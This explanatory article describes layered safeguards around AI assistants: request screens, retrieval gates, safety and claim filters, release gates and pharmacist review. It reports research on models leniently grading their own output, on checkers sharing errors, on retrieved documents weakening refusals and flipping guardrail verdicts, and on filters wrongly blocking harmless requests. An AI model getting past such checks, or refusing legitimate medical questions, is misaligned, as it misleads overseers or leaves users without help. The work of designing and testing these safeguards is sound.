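# Separating Generation from Release in AI Assistants: Filters, Retrieval Gating and Human Review

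## How an AI assistant writes an answer and where checks can sit

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, software that produces text by predicting what comes next, but the model is only one part of the system people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. One of those parts can be a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

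In an assistant with parts of that kind, what the user sees can differ from what the model writes. A *draft* is text that the model has written but no user has seen. *Release* is the step that makes a draft visible to the user. The simplest assistants release each word as the model produces it. The operator (the clinic, bank or company that runs the assistant) can instead hold the draft back while separate components check it.

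### From prompt to draft

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. After "Take this tablet with", for example, it might give "food" a probability of 0.5, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.02 (invented figures). The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

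A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. Two patients who type the same question can therefore get different drafts, and an operator who tested an answer last week can't assume the program will write the same one today.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to improve its predictions of the next word. This procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so a fluent false sentence can be quite probable. Many recent models also produce intermediate working, a "chain of thought", before the answer, and generate both token by token.

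Apart from its weights, the model has only the prompt to work from, which is the text that the program passes to it. Operators usually open the prompt with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user did not write. These can be as short as one sentence, such as an example in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* that describes the model as a helpful coding assistant specialising in Python. A clinic might use its system prompt to instruct the model not to diagnose and to direct emergencies to the ambulance service. The user's message comes after the system prompt.

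Developers train their models to put the operator first when the operator's and user's instructions conflict, a priority that Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* spells out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a longer ranking, in which some of OpenAI's own rules rank above both operator and user. But a system prompt is only text placed before other text, so it can make some drafts more likely than others but cannot stop a sentence from reaching the screen.

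The clinic's leaflets and opening hours are probably missing from the weights, or there only in an old version. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) supplies them without changing the weights. Search software finds passages in a collection of documents that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt alongside it. As Anthropic notes, the model does not have to do the searching, so an operator can put a rule between the search and the prompt.

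The gain from RAG can be large. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested a small open model on 400 factual questions. Without documents, its answers scored 17.4% on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answers. With retrieval and a set of checks on the output, they scored 84.1%. The search was easy, since each question came with only ten passages, nine of them irrelevant, and the right passage always ranked in the top three. Even so, about one answer in ten was unfaithful to the passages the model was given.

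### Changing the model or checking its output

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given, dangerous or harmless, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of the answers they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more answers, and training then makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. Some developers replace part of the human ranking with judgments from another model that applies written principles. When the aim is to prevent harm, this further training is usually called *safety training*. It alters the model's weights, which changes what the model tends to write.

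Training does not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable models, says that training hard against misuse can also make a model decline legitimate medical questions.

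An external check does not change the model's weights. It takes in a piece of text and returns a verdict, which other software acts on. This changes the text the user sees, but the draft may be as bad as before. Zhou and colleagues keep the rules and settings for their checks in a configuration that the operator controls, so the operator can revise a check without retraining anything, or replace the underlying model. A clinic that rents its model from a large company cannot redo the safety training, but it can make these changes.

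Most assistants use both trained refusals and separate checks. Zhou and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests through their model, first with only its trained refusals and then with added checks on the request and the draft answer. The checks cut the number of harmful requests that got through from 62 to 24, but raised the number of harmless requests turned away from 3 to 21.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an *International AI Safety Report* update published before the 2026 edition, list several places where a check can sit: the model's input, its internal computations, its chain of thought and its output. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the internal computations. That leaves the user's message, the documents and the draft to check.

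### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of these checks are *classifiers*, programs that sort items into categories such as "harmful" and "acceptable". Some are small models trained on labelled examples. Others are full language models given the draft and a question, such as whether the text contains harmful content. Either kind can return a score between 0 and 1, which the operator can cautiously read as the probability that the text is harmful.

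Before a system can act on a score, somebody has to pick a *threshold*, the score above which it acts. Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam classifier has scored at 0.99 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, the system sends both to the spam folder, while at 0.95 it sends only the first.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a bad request or draft that the check lets through (a "false negative"). A *false block* is an acceptable one that the check stops (a "false positive"). Raising the threshold makes the system block less, so false blocks go down and misses go up. Lowering it does the reverse. The table shows results for an imaginary classifier on 1,000 drafts, 50 of them harmful.

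| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (misses) | Acceptable, blocked (false blocks) | Acceptable, let through | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 2 | 152 | 798 | 24% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 910 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 26 | 6 | 944 | 80% | 48% |

The last two columns give the usual summary figures, precision and recall. Google defines *precision* as the proportion of a classifier's positive results that are correct. Here, that is the share of blocked drafts that were harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful drafts that the check blocked.

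Precision = harmful drafts blocked ÷ all drafts blocked

Recall = harmful drafts blocked ÷ all harmful drafts

In the middle row, precision is 40 ÷ (40 + 40), or 50%, and recall is 40 ÷ (40 + 10), or 80%.

The best row depends on how much harm each type of error does, which can't be calculated from these numbers. A clinic may accept 152 needless blocks to reduce its misses to 2, but a shop that answers questions about shoe sizes would not. Google advises against defaulting to a threshold of 0.5 when one type of error is worse than the other or when one category is rare.

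Precision falls sharply when harmful drafts are rare. Suppose that only 5 drafts in 1,000 are harmful, and the same classifier runs at a threshold of 0.6. It catches 4 of the 5, so recall is still 80%. But it also blocks about 42 of the 995 acceptable drafts, so precision drops to 4 in 46, or about 9%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of drafts that are harmful. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the operator needs a classifier that better separates harmful drafts from acceptable ones.

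### One question from start to finish

Zhou and colleagues divide the work around a model into four decisions: whether to accept the request, which policy applies, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. They point out that an assistant with no explicit release decision in effect releases everything. Other designs divide the sequence into more steps. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes to a clinic's assistant one evening to ask whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back.

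The message first goes to the *request screen*, which checks what the user has typed before the assistant fetches documents or writes an answer. A question about two common medicines is routine for a clinic, so it passes.

The next step is the *retrieval gate*, a rule that determines whether to look anything up and which documents may reach the model. For this question, it allows the clinic's medicine leaflets and the patient's own prescription list but blocks everyone else's records. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends enforcing access rights before retrieval, not only after an answer exists.

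The next step is *drafting*. The program combines the system prompt, the documents and the question, and the model writes three sentences: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller. One or two ibuprofen tablets will do no harm."

The draft then goes through two checks. The *safety filter*, a classifier or rule, checks whether the draft could cause harm and gives it a middling score. The *claim filter* compares the factual statements with the evidence. It finds support in the leaflets for the first two sentences but not the third.

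Both results go to the *release gate*, which collects the results of all the checks and decides whether to release the draft, revise it, send it to a person or block it. This clinic requires any answer about a patient's own prescription to go to a pharmacist, so the gate sends the draft to one with the third sentence flagged. *CareGraph* (Ghawate and Patil, 2026) describes a health assistant built on the same principle, that a draft can be finished without being fit for release.

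At the *human approval* stage, the pharmacist on duty reads the question, the draft and the leaflet passages. She deletes the flagged sentence, adds a line asking the patient to ring the clinic if he has already taken any ibuprofen, and approves the rest. The patient sees an answer only after she has approved it.

The *log* keeps the message, the documents, the draft, the result of each check, the pharmacist's changes and the text that went out. Zhou and colleagues built their system to log passes as well as blocks, because letting something through is also a decision. If the clinic later learns that one of its leaflets was out of date, it can look up which patients received answers based on that leaflet and write to them.

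## Reasons for letting a separate component decide on release

In the warfarin example, the model wrote the answer, but a gate and a pharmacist decided whether the patient would see it. The clinic could have saved time by asking the model to check its own work. The arguments against doing so concern errors, upkeep, records, professional licensing and liability, and they do not all support the same design.

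### Older forms of the rule

Banks have long used a "four-eyes" rule, under which one employee enters a large payment and a second must approve it before the money leaves. Newspapers have lawyers read risky stories before printing them, and scientific journals send papers to reviewers who had no part in writing them. Having a second person who can stop the payment or the story only helps if that person actually checks it.

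Computer security researchers turned the idea into a specification in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes an expert panel's proposal for a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt to use data or a program against a list of what that user may do. The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the time failed the size requirement because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

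A release gate can meet all three requirements if it is a short program that reads the verdicts of the checks and applies fixed rules. The filters that supply those verdicts usually can't, because a safety filter built on a language model may have billions of weights and nobody can test it on every possible draft. The gate may therefore apply its rules correctly to a wrong verdict.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), these principles built on five that Saltzer had drawn from Multics, an early multi-user system. One of the eight, *complete mediation*, requires a check on every access to every object and suspicion of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. A clinic that stores approved answers to common questions takes such a shortcut, so it has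 to withdraw the stored answers when a leaflet changes.

*Separation of privilege* means a mechanism needs two separately held keys to open, as a bank deposit box does, so that no single accident or deception is enough. *Fail-safe defaults* means the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse too much, which people soon notice, while a faulty rule for denying access tends to let things through unnoticed. An assistant that releases every draft unless a filter blocks it has the riskier default. At the least, a cautious operator would make the gate *fail closed*, which means it withholds the answer when a check crashes or returns no verdict.

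### Whether a model notices its own mistakes

The argument from error has two premises: a model may not notice its own mistakes, and a separate checker will make different ones. If both are true, the checker will stop some bad drafts that the model would have passed.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer and counted how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message, for example, would recover from about 28 in its own answer. The models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected.

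Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related leniency in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated computer code and other actions, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes straight after producing them. In one coding test, working code outscored faulty code 99% of the time when the model rated it in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model rated it in the same response that produced it. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The leniency appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written the code.

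These results are evidence against asking a model to approve its draft in the same pass, but they don't yet show that the checker has to be a different model. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same models were shown those errors as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Even in a separate check, a model may miss most of the errors it missed before.

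### Degrees of independence

The component that checks a draft can differ from the one that writes it in context, weights, inputs or owner, and an operator can change one of these without changing the others.

Changing the context takes the least effort, since the operator only has to open a new session with the same model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script containing 150 planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly lower than the fresh-session score. Song had first reported that fresh sessions clearly outperformed the single review, but the advantage disappeared when he averaged all the usable runs.

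The reviewer can be a different model, with different weights from the writing model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same material, tested pairs of reviews. One fresh review by the writing model and one review by a model from another company together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The weakest outside model did no better than the writing model.

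Different models also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

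The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose that two checkers examine the same bad drafts, and that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss:

Both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors, which is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. If one checker misses 10% of 1,000 bad drafts and the other misses 5%, only 5 drafts get past both when ρ is 0. In the worst case, the weaker checker also misses every draft that the better one misses, and 50 get past both.

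Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations in 15 open models that judged whether fixed statements were true. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal computations, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, going from the first figure to the second would reduce the shared misses from about 29 to 22. Keeping two models of the same family but halving the weaker one's miss rate would reduce them to about 20. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements with the same method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An operator choosing a checker should probably give more weight to its accuracy than to its family.

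The checker's inputs can matter as much as its weights. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety filters on more than 6,000 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Adding the passages reversed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, and 72% of those reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the filters judged answers instead, 8.4% of their verdicts reversed. Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

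That is a reason to show a safety filter only the question and the draft. But a filter without the patient's prescription list can't detect that ibuprofen is dangerous for this patient. The claim filter needs the leaflets too. The clinic has to choose inputs for each check separately, because some checks would give worse verdicts if they shared fewer inputs with the writer.

A checker from a different company may still make many of the same errors as the writer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Using a different type of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models tended to make the same errors when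 grading. Separate ownership can still be useful because one supplier's faulty update will not change both the writer and the checker, and the company selling the writer does not control the verdict on its drafts.

### Changing the check and keeping its records

New dangers can appear faster than a developer can retrain a model. An external filter needs no retraining, so the operator can respond sooner. For example, if a medicines regulator issues a warning about a drug in the morning, a clinic can add a rule by lunchtime that sends every draft naming the drug to a pharmacist.

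This argument is strong for an operator who rents a model, but weaker when the operator replaces the model and keeps the filter. She and colleagues found that answers from different models disrupted the filters to different degrees, so a filter that worked well on the old model's drafts needs to be tested again on the new model's.

Anderson's panel had little faith in security added to a finished system, because users who could run their own programs could seize control of the operating system beneath it. A patient who can only type questions has no such access to the clinic's release gate. An assistant that can run code on the same machine as its gate might have it, so the operator would need to put the gate where the assistant cannot tamper with it.

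One argument for separate checks is that they make the system easier to audit. To find out why a bad answer went out, the operator needs to know which checks ran and what they returned. Software can store a separate check's result with the draft, the rule and the filter version, whereas when a model refuses because of its training, the only record may be the wording of the refusal. Ghawate and Patil, for instance, archive intermediate outputs and failures as well as finished answers.

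An operator could also ask the writing model for a verdict and store that, so the argument supports a separate component only if the record should not come from the component under examination. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured is a good reason to accept that premise. A stored score is also limited as evidence, because it can show that a draft scored 0.4 when the threshold was 0.6, but not whether 0.4 was the right score.

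### Who may give the advice and who answers for it

Many countries reserve certain acts, such as prescribing a medicine, for people with a licence. A language model has no licence, so if its answer amounts to a reserved act, a licensed person has to authorise it before it reaches the patient.

The reasoning is valid, but it applies only to answers that require a licence to give. Giving the clinic's opening hours doesn't require one, but telling a patient to stop taking warfarin tonight may well. General information about ibuprofen falls somewhere in between, and which answers need a licence depends on local law. The argument also supports human approval specifically, because even a classifier that never made a mistake would lack the pharmacist's authority.

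A signature is also not enough if nobody has read the draft. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before getting access to information, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. If the clinic's pharmacist approves every draft within two seconds, the rule is being followed without that judgment.

The argument from liability applies more widely. The organisation that deploys an assistant is responsible for what the assistant tells people, so it should check the answers before releasing them.

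*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, supports the first premise. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

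Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 dollars.

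The Air Canada decision should not carry too much weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it to fellow law academics as a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the ruling leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

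The ruling also doesn't mention release gates. It requires reasonable care, which an operator might show in other ways, such as limiting the chatbot to fixed texts that staff have approved. But the chatbot's answer contradicted the policy on the page it linked to, which is the kind of mistake a claim filter is meant to catch. An airline might decide that occasionally paying a few hundred dollars is cheaper than checking every answer, but a refund can't undo the harm if a clinic gives a patient wrong advice about warfarin.

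### Objections and replies

A separate check can be worth having even if it doesn't catch everything. The checks that Zhou and colleagues added were far from perfect, yet they stopped more than half of the harmful requests that the model's own refusals had let through. Critics point out that the checker is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the model that writes the answer, so it is bound to miss things. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give theoretical support for this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed models, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful requests or answers from harmless ones.

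A narrow task also makes up for some of the checker's weakness. Comparing one sentence with one leaflet takes less knowledge than answering the patient's question, but this advantage shrinks when the checker has to rely on its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers and found that each judge understated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it marked right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak checker that relies on its own knowledge both misses errors and stops correct drafts.

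Another objection is that better training could make filters unnecessary. Tsui provides some support for this, finding that training on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the gap between how well a model corrects others' errors and how well it corrects its own by 76%. As drafts improve, bad ones become rarer, which lowers a filter's precision. The checker may also share the errors that remain, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. For a shop answering questions about shoe sizes, good training may one day leave too few errors to justify a filter.

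The reply is stronger where one bad answer can do serious harm. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes external safeguards as intended to prevent harm even when the underlying model has weaknesses. Nobody can yet rule out such weaknesses by training. Developers use external checks as well as training. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring and access control alongside filtering the training data and training the model further. Training also can't update a model with a leaflet that the clinic rewrote this morning or give the model a licence.

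Checks cost money, delay the answer and stop some acceptable drafts. These false blocks add up when any one check can stop a draft. If two checks each wrongly stop 4% of acceptable drafts and their errors are unrelated, together they stop 7.8%. The total is lower if the checks tend to wrongly stop the same drafts, whereas a tendency to miss the same bad drafts lets more of those through. Repeating a check can also make results worse. Song cites his own earlier experiment, in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

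The operator can limit these drawbacks by matching the checks to the stakes. An answer about opening hours may need only a quick rule-based check, while one about a patient's own prescription can wait for a pharmacist to review it. This approach depends on sorting questions correctly, because a dangerous question mistaken for a routine one will get only the quick check.

Finally, having many checkers can leave nobody responsible. The bank clerk and the manager each check a payment less carefully because the other checks it too. With an assistant, the model's supplier may blame the filter, the filter's supplier may blame the threshold that the clinic chose, and the clinic may blame the pharmacist who clicked "approve".

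*Moffatt* suggests that the company that put the assistant on its website is liable to the customer. The ruling does not settle how that company should share the loss with its suppliers, since none of them was a party to the case. A single release gate helps assign responsibility inside the organisation if one named person is in charge of its rules. That person can answer for which checks a draft must pass, who may override them and what happens when one fails, though not for every sentence the model writes.

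## Screening the request and limiting what is retrieved

An operator can prevent some bad answers before the model writes anything. The request screen checks the user's message, and the retrieval gate controls which documents reach the model. Stopping a request this early avoids generating a draft and running several checks. But the screening decision is based on the question alone, and a question such as "How much paracetamol is too much?" may come from a careful parent or from someone in danger.

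### What the request screen does

The simplest screen reads only the latest message, which may not be enough. "What if I took all of them?" is alarming after a conversation about sleeping tablets and harmless after one about free appointment slots. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* how Wysa, their company's commercial chatbot, uses a person's earlier messages to interpret the latest one.

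The screen then sorts the message into a category. *ECHO* (2026), a design for a health assistant, has nine: general questions, medication, mild stress, chronic conditions, non-acute injuries, acute medical risk, harmful treatments, manipulation and risk of self-harm. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), which describes an assistant for patients who have left hospital, has four: life-threatening, routine, administrative, and invalid or malicious. Extra categories are worth having only if the operator would treat the messages in them differently. A clinic's screen might have these exits:

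| Message | Exit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| "Is ibuprofen all right with warfarin?" | Proceed | The retrieval gate looks for documents |
| "What time do you open on Saturday?" | Fixed reply | The patient sees the opening hours |
| "I've got chest pain and my arm is numb" | Person | The patient sees the emergency number, and the screen alerts the duty clinician |
| "Write me a prescription for morphine" | Refusal | The patient sees a short refusal and how to book an appointment |

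*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches more than 30,000 internal documents for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Its screen, which is in daily use, can let a question proceed, send a fixed reply or refuse.

Staff can check the wording of a fixed reply once, in advance. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for technical-support staff at a Romanian government agency that gives fixed replies when someone asks for current records. If someone asks for a beneficiary's tax number, a model might copy one from an old support ticket and present it as up to date. The assistant instead replies that it has no access to live data. Mușetoiu found such rules more reliable than instructions in the prompt, at least with small models. The clinic has the same problem when a patient asks for his latest blood test and the newest letter in the collection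 is a year old.

A system can refuse a request without giving a reason. *ECHO* sends a generic refusal when it classifies a message as manipulation, so that the sender learns nothing about the screening. For the other unsafe categories, it gives specific advice, such as seeking emergency care or asking a doctor about a treatment.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the screen crashes. CERN's screen fails open, so the question goes ahead. That is reasonable for physicists looking up software manuals, who probably lose more from an outage than from an unscreened question. A clinic's screen should fail closed, but with a fixed reply that includes the emergency number, because a patient it turns away may be in danger.

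### Messages that signal a crisis

If a patient writes that she wants to end her life, the clinic should not leave the reply to the model, because the draft could be wrong and checking it would take time. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of 21 chatbots, some of which do not use the model to answer such messages. One, a personal assistant by Vossen and colleagues, uses ChatGPT for ordinary supportive conversation. When it detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it bypasses ChatGPT and sends a fixed reply that points the user to crisis lines.

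In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, such messages go straight to a clinician, as do reports of chest pain, severe bleeding or a severe allergic reaction. The paper argues that no language model should stand between a patient and urgent help. The triggers are fixed clinical indicators that work independently of the model, and this is meant to protect patients however they phrase the message.

This argument treats recognising a crisis and replying to it as one problem. There is a strong case for a fixed reply, because most people in a given kind of crisis need the same first response, and clinicians can write it in advance. Relying on fixed triggers is harder to justify, because a rule that looks for "chest pain" misses "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me".

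*InvisibleBench* (2025) shows how much detecting a crisis depends on the user's phrasing. It tested four general-purpose models on 17 scenarios, with another model provisionally judging the results. On average, the models detected 36.9% of explicit statements, such as "I want to die", but only 13.8% of indirect ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 58.3% and 31.2% respectively. *InvisibleBench* concludes that assistants need fixed rules to route people in crisis. The figures do show that these models, now a year or more old, should not have been the only means of detecting a crisis. But fixed rules are likely to help most with explicit statements, which the models already detected more often.

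*ECHO* combines the two methods. It first checks each message for fixed patterns, and a match on a crisis pattern brings up the patient's emergency contacts without calling the model. Messages that match no pattern go to a trained classifier. The designers gave missed unsafe messages a weight of 15 in training, which pushes the classifier towards blocking safe messages rather than missing unsafe ones.

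Gupta and colleagues measured that trade-off in one layer of Wysa's screen. Therapists had sorted messages into six kinds of risk, including panic attacks, trauma and child abuse, and a seventh category for no risk. Six language models then classified about 1,700 test messages twice, once with similar messages that the therapists had labelled and once without. This is a form of retrieval, but the screen looks up labelled examples to judge the request rather than documents to answer it.

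The examples helped the weakest model most. GPT-4.1 nano's recall for panic attacks rose from 16.3% to 73.6%, and for child abuse from 2.7% to 50.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall for panic attacks rose from 56.3% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 90.7% to 63.5%. It also labelled about a quarter of the harmless messages as risky, up from a tenth.

Gupta and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because Wysa sends flagged messages for further review rather than acting on them directly. The same error rate would be harder to defend if flagged messages led to a harsher response. Clare R, one of the chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, blocks further use of the app after referring someone to crisis services. Showing a phone number in response to a harmless message briefly annoys the user, but locking them out takes away a service they may depend on.

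The accuracy of most crisis screens is unknown. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that developers had mostly not reported it before deployment. Five of the studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which protected those people but limited what could be learned about how the chatbots handle them. HopeBot, which relied on structured prompts, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the sender to emergency care.

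### The case for screening before retrieval

Egan and colleagues screen the request before the search so that the retrieved documents cannot affect the screening result. This is useful because documents may make the model more likely to answer a harmful request, and may also make a filter worse at recognising one.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how retrieved text affects the safety of a model's answers. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models from 2023 and 2024, with and without the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. A safety classifier judged the answers. In eight of the eleven models, unsafe answers became much more common when the paragraphs were included. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

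Only 5.3% of searches returned any paragraphs that the judges marked as unsafe. Out of 1,000 harmful questions, Llama-3-8B would give about 17 unsafe answers to the 53 with an unsafe paragraph, and about 75 to the 947 without one. With no documents, it would give 3 unsafe answers to all 1,000 questions. A gate that removed every dangerous document would therefore not have prevented most of the unsafe answers.

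An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when using safe documents. In some, the model had used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, and in others it had added its own knowledge despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources looks too unlike the examples in safety training to trigger a refusal. The effect varied a good deal between models. With safe documents, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o.

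A search can return documents that contain the harmful answer or documents that are only on the same topic. To separate these cases, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the harmful reference answer.

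| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These figures measure accuracy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser assessed harm separately, counting a reply as unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the classifiers seem to have missed some replies they should have flagged, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. In other accurate replies that were not flagged, the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only. But every model had its highest harm rate when a document contained the answer.

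The results for documents on the same topic only partly agree with those of An and colleagues. Three of the five models gave about as many harmful replies with these documents as without them, or fewer. Phi's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen's rose clearly. Perhaps some of the Wikipedia paragraphs that the earlier judges passed as safe contained part of an answer, or perhaps documents are less likely to lead the newer models to give harmful replies. Either way, an operator cannot assume that a model that refuses a harmful question without documents will also refuse it with them.

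Neither study tested a request screen, so they support using one only indirectly. If documents weaken trained refusals, there is more to gain from stopping a harmful request before the model receives any documents. How many harmful requests a screen would stop depends on its recall.

Documents also disrupt filters, as the tests by She and colleagues showed. Their measure, the *flip rate*, is the share of verdicts that change when documents accompany the text:

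Flip rate = |{*x* : *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x* with documents)}| ÷ *N*

Here *x* is a request, *g*(*x*) is the filter's verdict on it, safe or unsafe, and *N* is the number of requests tested. The vertical bars mean "the number of". For a filter that checks answers, *x* is a question with its answer. On average, filters changed 10.9% of their verdicts on harmful requests and 8.4% on answers. On harmful requests, the best filter changed about 3% and the worst 24%.

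A low flip rate doesn't mean that a filter is accurate, since a filter that passed everything would have a flip rate of zero. It also matters whether verdicts change for the worse. Most changed verdicts on harmful requests did, as did 64% of the 150 changed verdicts on answers that the researchers checked by hand.

The pattern reversed on harmless requests. She and colleagues used 1,569 requests that look dangerous but are not, which filters often block by mistake. Adding documents changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. But the documents seem to have pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request was harmful, so they reduced false blocks but let more harmful requests through. An operator can get that result more predictably by raising the threshold for blocking, so the corrections are a weak argument for showing the documents to the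 screen.

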